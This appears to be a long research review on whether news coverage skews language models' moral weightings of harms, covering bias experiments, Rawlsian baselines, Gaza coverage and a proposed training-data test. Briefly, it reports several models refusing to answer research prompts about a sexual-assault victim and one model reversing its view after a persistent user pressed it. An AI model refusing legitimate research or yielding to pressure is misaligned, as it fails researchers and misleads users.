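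Explaining the effect to the models backfired. Their gifts to Rokia stayed the same, but their gifts to the statistical victims fell by 18 cents. Raiyan considers this a close match to the results of Small and colleagues, although in that study the explanation lowered gifts to the identified child.

In the task most like the health department's request, models could divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the millions affected by the same crisis, or keep some of the money. On average, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28. That is a gap of $1.19, up from 16 cents when the models considered each cause separately. Raiyan lists side-by-side comparison among the remedies because Rokia received slightly less than when the causes were separate, but the two causes now had to share the same $5. If models divided real budgets the same way, putting a murder victim's story next to the statistics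 on heart disease would not be enough to correct their advice.

### Whether models respond to numbers of lives

In another of Raiyan's experiments, the average gift fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million. When each victim had a full story, one child and a group of eight received almost the same amount. Raiyan thinks gifts should rise with the number of victims, and so considers both results failures to take numbers into account. That standard is debatable, since $5 may buy the same amount of help whether one child needs it or eight do, but giving less because more people are suffering is harder to defend.

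Models are much more sensitive to numbers when their choice determines how many people live. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others. It varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1 and kept the characters' other features fixed. When the dilemmas were presented as text, most models became much more willing to act as the ratio improved. Llama 3.2 90B, for example, acted about 10% of the time at 1:10 and 60% at 10:1.

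This is good evidence that models don't ignore scale, but nobody in these dilemmas had a story that could outweigh the numbers. Llama also largely stopped responding to the numbers when Yang and colleagues presented the same dilemmas as pictures in the style of a video game, with the text inside the picture. It acted between 30% and 35% of the time whatever the ratio. A written description of the picture had little effect, so the extra detail probably wasn't the cause. The pictures weren't news photographs, but the result is a reason to test whether a photograph of a victim would have a similar effect.

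### Missing persons

News coverage favours some identifiable victims over others, and missing persons are a well-known example. The American journalist Gwen Ifill coined the term "missing white woman syndrome" because young, attractive, middle-class white women who disappear get more coverage than missing women of colour and men. In 2021, the disappearance of Gabby Petito became a major story in the United States, while few people heard about Daniel Robinson, a Black man who had gone missing earlier that year.

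*Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* (Long, McCray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would make similar choices. The researchers told eight models to act as an assignment editor at a newspaper in Charlotte, Minneapolis or Phoenix. In each trial, the model read 20 invented cases and chose a fixed number, such as two or five, for in-depth reporting. They assigned race and gender at random and kept them balanced, so a model that ignored both would choose every group equally often.

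Seven of the eight models chose people labelled Black more often than people labelled white, and GPT-4o chose them about twice as often. The eighth, a reasoning model called Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose both about equally. When the cases also included Latino and Asian people, models usually chose Black people most often, then Latino, white and Asian people. OpenAI's o3-mini, the only other reasoning model, also chose fairly evenly among groups.

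The preference mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced the labels with names that suggested race. It returned when they gave both a name and a label. The models therefore seem to have responded much more to the word "Black" than to what a name might imply.

This is the opposite of the racial skew in news coverage. Long and colleagues suspect that post-training overcorrected for that skew, but they also consider two explanations based on text. Models may have learned from writing about racial inequality, or they may associate some groups with greater danger. The first would still be a media effect, because journalists have written a lot about missing white woman syndrome, and a model could learn from this criticism that Black victims get too little attention.

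The choices did match news coverage on gender. About 60% of the people chosen were female, although only half of the cases were. Models could have learned this preference from news reports, or from crime fiction in which women and girls disappear. It could also be a reasonable judgment, since, as Long and colleagues point out, a missing woman may be at greater risk of violence. Cases with signs of foul play usually attract reporters, but models chose them about as often as expected by chance. Models differed widely on children, who made up about 75% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices and 25% of o3-mini's.

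For a follow-up poster, Long and colleagues tested newer models. Most still preferred Black missing persons, and the bias was again much smaller when only names suggested race. They also found that the instructions affected the level of bias, whereas different instructions had produced nearly identical choices in the original study. However, the poster's instructions differed more from each other, with some telling the model to treat people equally and others telling it to promote social justice, so the newer models may not be any more responsive to instructions than the old ones.

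In this task, models judged what was newsworthy, so it measured attention and not moral weighting. An editor might choose a case because other newspapers have neglected it, without thinking that the victim's life matters more than others'.

Raiyan found a weak preference for identified patients in places such as the United States. Models gave $4.08 to those who needed medical treatment there and $3.80 to those in sub-Saharan Africa. Statistical victims in the two places received nearly the same amount. The gap between identified patients fits the tendency of news coverage to favour victims close to its audience, but Raiyan attributes it largely to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 and $2.76. It also conflicts with the exchange-rate experiments, where several models ranked African lives highest. A model's preference between countries may therefore depend on whether the prompt describes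 a patient or only gives a number and a nationality.

### Whether models see victims as better people

News reports often praise victims, for example by quoting neighbours who remember their kindness. Research has found that people judge someone to be more moral just because another person has wronged them, which is called the virtuous victim effect. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models with a story about Lucia, a student who lends a classmate an iPad. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia behaves the same way in both, so her moral character should get the same rating.

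Every model rated Lucia higher as a victim. On a nine-point scale, the difference was 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.9 for ChatGPT 5 Instant, 1.4 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human benchmark was 0.5. Liu used a single story and averaged only ten answers per model and version, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

A second story, about a sexual assault, was less informative because several models refused to answer some versions. People tend to give a lower rating to a victim who at first consented to intimacy. Only the two ChatGPT models answered both the version with earlier consent and the version without it, and they gave the victim the maximum score of 9 each time. News reports have often blamed victims in such cases, so post-training, or writing that criticises victim-blaming, seems a more likely explanation for this result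 than news coverage.

The higher ratings for Lucia could have many sources. Folk tales and novels are full of innocent victims, charity appeals rarely mention a recipient's faults, and reviewers in post-training may reward sympathy. The test measured how models rated the victim's character, not whether they would spend more to protect somebody they rated as virtuous.

### What models emphasise in their answers

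A model can also favour a subject by giving it more space or putting it first. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) studied which information 13 models prioritise by asking them to summarise documents in 200 words, then in 100, 50, 20 and 10. The information a model kept in its shortest summaries was presumably what it prioritised most.

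How often a kind of information appeared in a genre did not by itself predict whether models kept it in summaries. For example, only 26% of the medical trial abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but models consistently included those effects when summarising the abstracts. This is evidence that models do not always rank common subjects above rare ones. It is only indirect evidence about news, because the researchers counted frequency in small sets of mostly technical documents, not in the models' training text.

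The models' priorities also matched experts' ratings only weakly. Physicians gave a trial's significant statistical results the highest possible importance rating, but models mostly left statistical significance out of their shorter summaries. When Trienes and colleagues asked models directly what was important, the answers only weakly to moderately matched what the models kept in their summaries. A model might therefore leave death rates out of a memo to the health department even if it ranks deaths as most important when asked.

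Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, applied a similar method to 28 debates, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They started with a fixed list of 243 arguments and collected 6,645 answers from eight models, at lengths from 50 words upwards. They then measured which arguments the models kept in short answers, which came first and how many words each received.

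All eight models favoured libertarian arguments on social questions and left-wing arguments on economic ones, both in which arguments they kept and in how much space they gave them. On average, 62.5% of answers on social questions opened with a libertarian argument, compared with about 52% if the opening argument were chosen at random from the list. On economic questions, 57.3% opened with a left-wing argument, compared with about 53% at random, so the economic lean in openings was slight, and it rested on only nine debates. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not judge whether the favoured arguments were better, and they did not measure news coverage or training text.

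Post-training is a strong rival explanation for differences in what models emphasise. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared how often pretrained and post-trained models raised each of 48 topics. Post-training made models mention renewable energy much more often and nuclear energy less often. It also suppressed proposals for social and political change or alternative economic systems. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for a large post-trained model as for a smaller pretrained one, although part of that difference came from model size.

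The pretrained versions had already learned from any news in their training text, so the changes due to post-training must have another source. Post-training could likewise put homicide first on a model's list of county problems even if crime reporting had no effect.

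## What human judgment should a model be compared with?

An evaluator who finds that a model gives one homicide as much weight as three deaths from heart disease still has to decide whether that is too much. In principle the standard is considered human judgment, but nobody can look that up, so the evaluator has to use a substitute.

### Considered judgment and reflective equilibrium

The idea comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In an early paper, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls set out whose moral judgments should count and when. The judges need only ordinary intelligence. But they must know the facts of the case, be willing to change their minds, try to allow for their own prejudices, and be able to imagine what each interest means to the people who have it. Even then, a judgment counts only if:

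- the judge has nothing to gain or fear from the decision
- the judge has looked carefully into the facts and heard all sides
- the case is a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one
- the judge feels certain of the answer
- other competent judges decide similar cases the same way
- the judge did not get the answer by deliberately applying an ethical theory, since Rawls wanted to use these judgments to test theories

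Most tests of language models would fail the condition about real cases. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases because he wanted problems that people know and have had a chance to think about, and few people have thought about exchanging Kenyan lives for Norwegian ones. The condition about agreement matters even more. If a third of competent judges decided one way, a third decided the other and the rest didn't know, Rawls would count none of their judgments. People may well be this divided over homicide and heart disease, in which case there would be no single considered judgment for a model to depart from.

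*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) uses a shorter list, which excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. A resident's judgments about crime in the week after a shooting would often be excluded. Rawls treated the firmest convictions that remain, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as provisional fixed points that any theory of justice should fit. In his method, people look for principles that fit these fixed points and could settle the cases they are less sure about. If a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other, continuing until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

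A resident of the health department's county might start by thinking that one homicide is as bad as three deaths from heart disease, and explain that murder victims lose more years of life. But that principle implies that the murder of an 80-year-old matters less than a fatal heart attack at 40. The resident can't accept this, and adds that a killing also wrongs its victim. Deaths caused by drunk drivers also involve a wrong, though, and the resident had never given those extra weight. The resident must now raise the weight for drunk driving, lower the weight for homicide or find a relevant difference between the two kinds of death. The final ratio could still be three to one, or it could be quite different.

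Rawls called the assignment of weights "an essential and not a minor part of a conception of justice", but expected people who weigh principles by intuition to arrive at different weights. He left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium, and assumed that people would either roughly agree or divide along a few main lines. An evaluator might therefore do better to compare a model with a range of human weights than with a single number. If careful people arrive at weights between 1:1 and 4:1, that range would include a model at 3:1 but exclude one at 10:1.

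### Whether reflection only tidies up prejudice

The utilitarian philosophers Richard Brandt and Richard Hare objected that people's moral judgments come from upbringing, superstition and historical accident, and that making them consistent does not make them credible. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, summarises the objection as "coherent fictions are still only fictions". If the resident's three-to-one ratio came from decades of crime reporting, the resident might keep adjusting principles until they supported it.

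In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) developed this objection using brain scans by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a stranger in front of it to save the five. Greene found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered personal violence such as pushing. Singer argues that people evolved a strong reaction to close-range violence because it was the only kind possible for most of human evolution. He thinks this history gives the reaction no moral authority.

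A stabbing might seem worse than a heart attack partly for the same reason. But Singer compared two ways of killing someone, so his argument doesn't show that a killing is no worse than a death from disease. It does give the resident a reason to ask whether anything besides a gut reaction justifies giving homicide extra weight.

Thinking harder may not be enough to remove such influences. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a study in which the order and wording of moral questions affected professional philosophers' answers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

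Defenders of Rawls reply that the objection works mainly against narrow reflective equilibrium, in which people find principles to match their existing views and make only minor corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, people also test their views against rival moral theories and what they know about the world, including psychology and the media. The resident would learn how much more coverage homicide gets per death than heart disease, and would have to consider whether to keep the ratio of three to one. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* adds that other people's beliefs can help expose a prejudice. The alternatives also have trouble escaping bias. Brandt wanted to rely on desires that survive criticism by facts and logic, but the society that shaped people's moral judgments also shaped their desires.

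Singer has no objection to a wide version of reflective equilibrium that could lead people to reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks it is then no longer a distinctive method. Distinctiveness matters less to an evaluator than to a philosopher, because an evaluator only needs a standard that could, in principle, expose the influence of news coverage. Wide reflective equilibrium could do this, but Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the process.

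### When unequal attention is justified

Reflection might also show that some of the inequality in coverage is reasonable, partly because a killing is a wrong as well as a death. Rawls argued that justice gives each person a protection that the welfare of everyone else cannot override, and criticised utilitarianism for adding up benefits and losses as though they all belonged to one person. Someone who agrees may think a county owes its residents protection from violence in a way it doesn't owe them protection from heart disease. But this doesn't give a ratio between the two. Rawls was objecting to sacrificing some people for the benefit of others, and a county that spends more on heart disease isn't sacrificing anyone in that sense.

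The press also holds powerful people to account. If officials hide the cause of a prisoner's death, months of reporting on that one death may be worthwhile, because nobody else may be able to expose them. This reason for coverage doesn't apply to most deaths from heart disease, where nobody is hiding the cause.

New information is usually worth more to readers than repeated information. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) points out that few people care that mortality rates are the same as yesterday. Someone who already knows that heart disease is the leading cause of death learns little from reading it again, but a report of a nearby shooting might change their route home.

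A newspaper can have good reason to cover a death because it is surprising, because it embarrasses an official, or because killing is wrong. Only the wrongness of killing is a reason to count a homicide for more than another death. A model that used the amount of coverage as a guide to moral importance would therefore go wrong even if the newspaper had excellent reasons for everything it printed. A mismatch between the amount of coverage and the number of deaths also does not by itself show that either the newspaper or the model has made a moral error.

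### Opinion surveys

The easiest baseline to obtain is a survey that asks people how they would divide the budget. Their answers reflect everything they care about, including wrongdoing and fear. But respondents usually answer quickly, without studying the facts or hearing the other side, and news coverage affects which problems they consider important. If crime reporting has pushed both the public and the model to a three-to-one ratio, their answers will match and the evaluator will find no distortion.

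Some philosophers treat survey answers as material to reflect on, not as final conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one project on social disadvantage in which researchers interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised their own theory in response. Another proposal is to ask the public about particular cases rather than general principles, which many people haven't worked out. The philosopher may reject some of the answers, but rejecting nearly all of them would hardly be taking the public seriously.

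### Measures of harm

An evaluator could count deaths or healthy years of life lost instead of surveying opinion. News coverage has little effect on death certificates, so it affects these measures much less than it affects surveys.

Counting deaths and counting healthy years lost can produce different weightings. If a typical homicide victim loses 50 healthy years and a typical person who dies of heart disease loses 10, one homicide equals five heart disease deaths when counting years but only one when counting deaths. A model that treats one homicide as equal to three heart disease deaths then gives homicide too much weight by deaths and too little by years.

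Both measures also leave out wrongdoing. An evaluator who treats them as the correct answer assumes that a killing is no worse than any other death that takes away the same number of years of life, which is part of what people disagree about. It is safer to use these measures to check a model's facts than to judge its moral weightings.

### Panels that deliberate

A panel that hears balanced evidence comes closest to the conditions Rawls described. In deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample and then give them balanced briefing papers. Participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. Their views can change a lot. In polls for Texas electricity companies in the 1990s, for example, participants became more willing to pay extra for renewable energy.

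A change like that shows that people answer differently after learning more, but it doesn't prove that the later answers are right. Organisers choose the briefing papers and the experts, which could affect the result. The order of the material could matter too, since a panel that starts with a murdered teenager's story might reach a different ratio from one that starts with a table of deaths. The county could run several panels with the material in different orders. If they all settled near the same ratio, that would be decent evidence of a stable judgment, although a weekend of discussion might not undo an influence that all the participants have shared for decades.

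### Tests of consistency

An evaluator can also check a model's answers for contradictions, which requires no outside standard. If the answers equate one homicide with three deaths from heart disease, and one death from heart disease with one death from a stroke, they should not also equate one homicide with one death from a stroke. A model might also answer that publicity has no bearing on the value of a life, then recommend more money for a victim when the prompt mentions that the case was on television.

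A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not which answer to change. Consistency also proves very little. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model can have highly consistent preferences and still value ten American lives about the same as one Japanese life. Brandt and Hare's objection applies to models too, since a distorted set of weightings can be perfectly coherent.

### What agreement with people establishes

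The benchmark *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely models and people agree about the seriousness of mistakes. The researchers collected 15,000 questions and used language models to estimate how much harm a wrong answer to each would do. They showed the models four questions at a time and asked which wrong answer would have the greatest consequences, and which the least, for an ordinary adult who relied on it. They combined the choices of several models into a single scale, on which the median question scores 2 and scores range from 0.07 to about 105.

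To check the scale, the researchers had 25 master's and doctoral students judge 1,500 of the questions. The questions were again in groups of four, and three students judged each group. The students' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Agreement improved as the researchers pooled more judgments from either the students or the models.

Models and students could have produced the 0.71 correlation just by ranking medical questions above trivia. Lei and colleagues tested this by shuffling the models' scores among questions from the same source, and none of 9,999 shuffles produced a correlation that high. So models and students also agreed to some extent about which questions within a source were more serious, but this test doesn't measure how closely.

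This is good evidence that pooled model judgments can roughly reproduce the order in which people rank consequences. It is much weaker evidence about moral weightings, because a ranking contains no ratios. If people rate the severity of three mistakes as 1, 2 and 3, and a model rates them as 1, 10 and 100, the rank correlation is perfect. Similarly, a model that weights a homicide as heavily as ten deaths from heart disease and a person who weights it as heavily as three would both rank the homicide as worse than one death from heart disease.

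The students also gave opinions, not considered judgments in Rawls's sense. They compared hypothetical errors without hearing evidence from anyone affected, and they may have picked up some of the same ideas about danger from the news as the models did. Where they and the models disagreed, either could have been right. The questions were also about how bad a wrong answer would be, so a high correlation would not show that models weigh victims or causes of death as people do.

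A sensible ranking also doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. Qwen3.7 Plus was one of the models that judged the consequences, but its score on a measure that penalises serious mistakes rose only from 0.663 to 0.666 when Lei and colleagues told it to consider the risk of each question before deciding whether to answer. The same instruction raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 0.606 to 0.749.

### Coverage of the Gaza war

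In some disputes, people disagree about what undistorted coverage would look like. AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass (2025), in *Media Coverage of War Victims*, studied more than 14,000 articles on the Gaza war from its first year, in the New York Times, the BBC, CNN and Al Jazeera English. They used a language model to find each reference to civilians and to label it as being about an individual or a group. The table shows the number of references to individuals for every 100 references to groups:

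| Outlet | Israelis | Palestinians |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 20 | 12 |
| New York Times | 16 | 8 |
| CNN | 13 | 9 |
| Al Jazeera English | 7 | 9 |

The difference was statistically significant for the three Western outlets but not for Al Jazeera. The Western outlets also published about as many stories about Israeli casualties as about Palestinian ones, although there were roughly 20 Palestinian casualties for every Israeli one. They therefore published about 20 times as many stories per Israeli casualty as per Palestinian casualty. Al Jazeera published eight stories about Palestinian casualties for every one about Israeli casualties, which is still about two and a half times as many per Israeli casualty. AlShebli and colleagues also found that Western journalists more often used language that cast doubt on Palestinian casualty figures.

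AlShebli and colleagues call the casualty comparison a crude baseline and don't expect coverage to match it exactly, partly because the attack of 7 October 2023 killed so many people in such a short time. The casualty totals also seem to include combatants, while the stories concern civilians. Israel largely kept foreign reporters out of Gaza, which must have made it harder to interview individual Palestinians. Still, they conclude that factors such as the shock of the attack cannot explain a gap this large.

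Aharon Cohen-Mohliver, who lectures on strategy at London Business School, argued almost the opposite in an opinion article for The Jewish Chronicle (2025). According to the article, the BBC and other trusted outlets repeated false or unverified claims against Israel and corrected them late, and language models have learned from that coverage. Cohen-Mohliver also objects that journalists widely reported extreme remarks by Israeli ministers without explaining that these were fringe positions, not government policy.

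The article's only evidence about models is one conversation with a model it does not name. When asked whether Western media had been biased towards or against Israel, the model repeatedly answered that they were biased in Israel's favour. Its answer changed only after Cohen-Mohliver had it score a sample of headlines and articles for bias. The model could have learned its first answer from the news, or from academic studies that reach the same conclusion. The change could reflect better evidence or pressure from a persistent user.

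AlShebli and colleagues measured news articles and did not test what any model had learned from them, so neither source establishes that coverage of the war distorted a model's moral weightings. AlShebli and colleagues also disagree with Cohen-Mohliver about what a fair article would contain. They treat one-sided doubt about Palestinian casualty figures as a bias, while Cohen-Mohliver complains that outlets repeated claims from Hamas without checking them. AlShebli and colleagues cite organisations that have declared the war a genocide, an accusation Cohen-Mohliver calls libellous.

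Both could be right about part of the coverage. An outlet can tell more personal stories about Israeli victims and also report accusations against the Israeli government without enough checking. A model trained on such articles might show more sympathy for an Israeli victim and judge the Israeli government more harshly than it would have with better reporting. A single score for how pro-Israeli or pro-Palestinian the model is could hide both errors.

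The usual baselines would not settle the wider dispute. Public opinion differs sharply between countries, casualty counts leave out intent and responsibility, and the two sides would struggle to agree on which briefing papers to give a panel. If informed and impartial people remain divided, an evaluator following Rawls's early paper would have no considered judgment to compare the model with.

Narrower questions make it easier to find a human judgment that people share. An evaluator could describe a nine-year-old killed at home in an air strike or a rocket attack, change only the child's nationality, and ask the model how serious the death is. People who disagree about nearly everything else in the war could still accept that the answer should be the same.

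## How could an evaluator detect the distortion?

Homicide and heart disease differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show whether coverage distorted a model's weighting. An evaluator needs many harms, and has to check whether the model gives extra weight to the ones that get extra coverage. The basic test has five steps:

1. Choose harms whose scale and coverage vary independently.
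2. Measure how much coverage each harm gets in the model's training text, or in news archives if the developer keeps that text secret.
3. Work out from the model's answers how heavily it counts each harm.
4. Put the same questions to people.
5. Estimate how closely the model's weightings follow coverage, holding the human weightings and the kind of harm fixed.

### Choosing the harms

If the deadliest harms on the list also got the most coverage, a model that ranked harms by deaths would give the same answers as one that ranked them by coverage. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, faced this problem with factual questions, such as which of two countries is larger. Larger countries tend to get more mentions in training text (correlation 0.62), so a model can often answer correctly by choosing the country mentioned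 more often. France and Brazil make a useful pair because Brazil is about 15 times as large but France gets three times as many mentions.

The evaluator needs harms that cover all four combinations of high or low death toll and high or low news coverage. COVID-19 in 2020 killed many people and got a lot of coverage, while a rare disease may kill few people and get little coverage. Heart disease kills many people but gets little coverage, and homicide kills far fewer but gets a great deal.

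An evaluator would also need to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of wrongdoing. Homicide and terrorism get heavy coverage and have culprits, whereas heart disease and strokes get little coverage and have none. An evaluator who tested only these four harms could not tell by any statistical method whether a model was responding to the coverage or to the culprit. Adding plane crashes and earthquakes would help, because they get heavy coverage and often nobody is to blame. Deaths from neglect in care homes would also help, because they involve wrongdoing but presumably make the news less often.

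### Counting coverage in training text

Some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, publish everything their models train on. An evaluator can then count how often each harm appears in that text. Scanning trillions of tokens for every search would take too long, so search tools build an index in advance.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there. All the places where "heart attack" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last of these places by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between them gives the count. With a trillion positions, it needs about 40 halvings to find each one.

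Such an index is several times the size of the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed version that is 44% of the text's size. It indexed 46 terabytes of text, including two well-known training collections, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl archives from early 2025. Anyone can search these through a public website, and counting a very short phrase takes less than half a second.

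Both tools find only exact matches, so a search for "heart attack" misses "cardiac arrest". *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program that also finds reworded phrases. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and looks for phrases close to the one the user typed. Longer phrases have far more possible rewordings, so the program builds them up word by word and drops any that never occur in the text. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. However, phrases with similar wording can describe different things. The program gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62, so an evaluator would have to read a sample of the matches.

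Counts of single words can also mislead, because a word can have several meanings. Our World in Data had to exclude articles about golf when it counted mentions of strokes. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) had GPT-4.1 remove ambiguous names, such as "us" for the United States, before they counted mentions of people, places and other subjects in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two Olmo models. Counts also miss sentences that refer to a subject without naming it. This may matter less than it seems, because *LMEnt* (2025) found that models were slightly better at answering questions about common facts when more of the training text named the subjects explicitly.

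A phrase count includes text that isn't news, such as pages on how to lower cholesterol. The evaluator should retrieve a sample of the matching documents, sort them into news, medical writing, fiction and so on, and estimate a separate count for each. If a model's weightings correlated with the news count but not the medical count, that would be much stronger evidence that news affected them than a correlation with the total count.

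### When the training text is secret

For most commercial models, the evaluator has to use a news archive as a stand-in for the training data, and a poor stand-in can hide a real effect. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often subjects appear in Wikidata, a large public database, with how often they appear in Dolma, an open training collection. The correlation was only 0.29, although some researchers had used databases like Wikidata to identify rare subjects.

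Random errors in the coverage measure bias the estimated elasticity towards zero. The estimate will be roughly the true elasticity multiplied by the square of the correlation between the measure and the real counts. With a correlation of 0.29, a true elasticity of 0.18 would be estimated at about 0.015, and the evaluator would probably conclude that coverage had no effect.

News archives may give better estimates than Wikidata of how often a subject appears in training text, but their accuracy probably depends on how common the subject is. Mozafari and colleagues found that visits to a subject's Wikipedia page had an average correlation of 0.76 with its count in the training text, but only 0.10 among the rarest subjects. Before relying on a news archive for a closed model, an evaluator could compare its counts with those from an open training collection and leave out harms for which the counts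 differ widely.

### Tracing an answer to documents

Document-tracing tools start from a model's answer instead of a phrase. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe one in *OLMoTrace* for the Allen Institute's open models. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training text, then keeps the longest and most unusual ones, about 23 for a typical answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. For one model, this covers 3.2 billion documents and takes about four and a half seconds per answer.

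The health department could use such a tool to see whether a recommendation about homicide shares phrases with news reports, campaign pages or public-health manuals. Any matches might suggest which kinds of text to vary in an experiment, but Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that the retrieved documents caused the answer.

### Measuring the model's weightings

An evaluator can use paired choices, in which the model chooses between averting a fixed number of deaths from one cause and a varying number from another. If a model prefers averting ten homicides to averting 20 deaths from heart disease, but has no preference when the second number is 30, it is counting one homicide as three deaths from heart disease. The question should give the victims' ages and say that both programmes are certain to work, so that the model's assumptions about these details don't affect its choice. Some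 choices should also use close numbers, such as ten against eleven, to distinguish a preference that only breaks ties from a large exchange rate.

Paired choices may also detect the influence of frequency better than direct ratings. When Mozafari and colleagues asked models how popular subjects were, rankings based on paired choices had an average correlation with the training counts of 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger. Ratings from 0 to 1,000 had correlations of 0.61 and 0.75. These figures are high partly because the subjects were the most common and the rarest from a larger sample. Among the common ones alone, the larger model's paired choices had a correlation of 0.51. Frequency is also reasonable evidence of popularity, so an effect is much easier to find here than in moral weighting.

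A budget allocation is closer to what the health department would ask for. But if each programme prevented the same number of deaths with every extra dollar, a consistent model would give the whole budget to one programme, and its answer would show only which one it ranked higher. The evaluator should instead provide a table showing how many deaths each additional $100,000 would prevent, with smaller gains as a programme grows. If the model stops funding the homicide programme when the next $100,000 would prevent either one homicide or three deaths from heart disease, it gives a homicide about three times the weight of a death from heart disease.

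Open questions show what a model raises on its own and how it argues. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) took 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from writing requests in real chatbot conversations. It combined them with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, to make about 2.5 million prompts. A language model labelled each answer on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, with a separate label for refusals. An evaluator could put homicide, heart disease and the other harms into the same templates and record how strongly each answer calls for action.

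The evaluator should report the three measures separately. Röttger and colleagues built their test partly because earlier work had found that models often take different positions on multiple-choice questions than in open-ended answers. If only the open-ended answers follow coverage, the evaluator has found an effect on attention rather than on moral weighting.

### Getting a human baseline

A panel of real people who have deliberated on balanced evidence should answer the same paired choices and budget questions that the model is given. Mazeika and colleagues used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly from census profiles. This costs less than convening a real panel, but simulated citizens could share the skew that the evaluator is looking for. If crime reporting has also influenced the real panel, controlling for its answers will remove part of the effect, and the test will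 underestimate the distortion.

### Calculating the coverage elasticity

With these measurements for each harm, the evaluator can fit the equation

ln W = a + e ln C + b ln H + k

where W is the model's weighting of one death from that harm, relative to one from heart disease. C is the coverage ratio, H is the panel's weighting and k is an adjustment for the kind of harm, such as violence, accident or illness. The coverage elasticity is e. If it is 0.1, a harm with 1% more coverage for its scale gets about 0.1% more weight.

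A simplified example with two harms shows how large an elasticity would matter. In the New York Times, heart disease had 2.8% of the coverage and 29% of the deaths that Our World in Data compared, so its coverage ratio was about 0.097. The ratio for homicide was 43, about 445 times higher. Suppose a model counts one homicide as three deaths from heart disease. If coverage explained all of the difference, the elasticity would be

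ln 3 / ln 445 ≈ 0.18

Now suppose a panel that has deliberated counts one homicide as two deaths from heart disease. The model's weighting is then only 1.5 times the panel's, and the elasticity needed to explain the rest is

ln 1.5 / ln 445 ≈ 0.07

The calculation assumes that coverage is the cause, but comparing only two harms can't establish that. A line always fits two points perfectly, and the result would be the same if the model gave homicide extra weight for some other reason, such as the victims' ages.

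Testing more harms reduces this problem, but the evaluator may need many. Suppose the logarithms of the coverage ratios have a standard deviation of 2, and the model's weightings typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of two, or about 0.7 in logarithms. With n harms, the standard error of the elasticity is about 0.7/(2√n). Fifty harms would give a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect an elasticity of 0.18 but not one of 0.07. An evaluator would need about 200 harms to have a good chance of detecting 0.07, and more if coverage is closely related to the kind of harm.

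### A similar test on factual questions

Chan and colleagues have used this kind of regression on factual comparisons. They predicted a model's choice between two countries from the ratio of their mentions in the training text, the ratio of their true sizes and their order in the question. They then removed one predictor at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.

Repeating this throughout training, they found that models tended to choose the more frequent name at first, then the name in a particular position, and finally the correct answer. Olmo 2 32B, a medium-sized open model, followed roughly the same order. In its earliest saved version, frequency was the best predictor of its answers on 15 of 18 tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong.

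To test whether frequency was the cause, Chan and colleagues trained small models on text that mentioned every country about equally often. The early preference for frequent names became much weaker, and the models learned the correct answers sooner. However, the researchers had to choose different documents to even out the mentions, which also changed the topics. They give the example of replacing articles on American politics with ones on tropical fruit in Madagascar.

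These results partly count against the idea that coverage becomes a weighting. Small models given too few correct comparisons to learn the task chose by answer position, not by frequency. Explicit comparisons between harms are also rare in ordinary text, so a model with no stable weighting of homicide and heart disease might just pick option A. But frequency still had some influence on the small models, which were more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name. An evaluator who tested only a small model could easily measure its preference for an answer position and mistake that for a moral view.

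### Swapping names in matched cases

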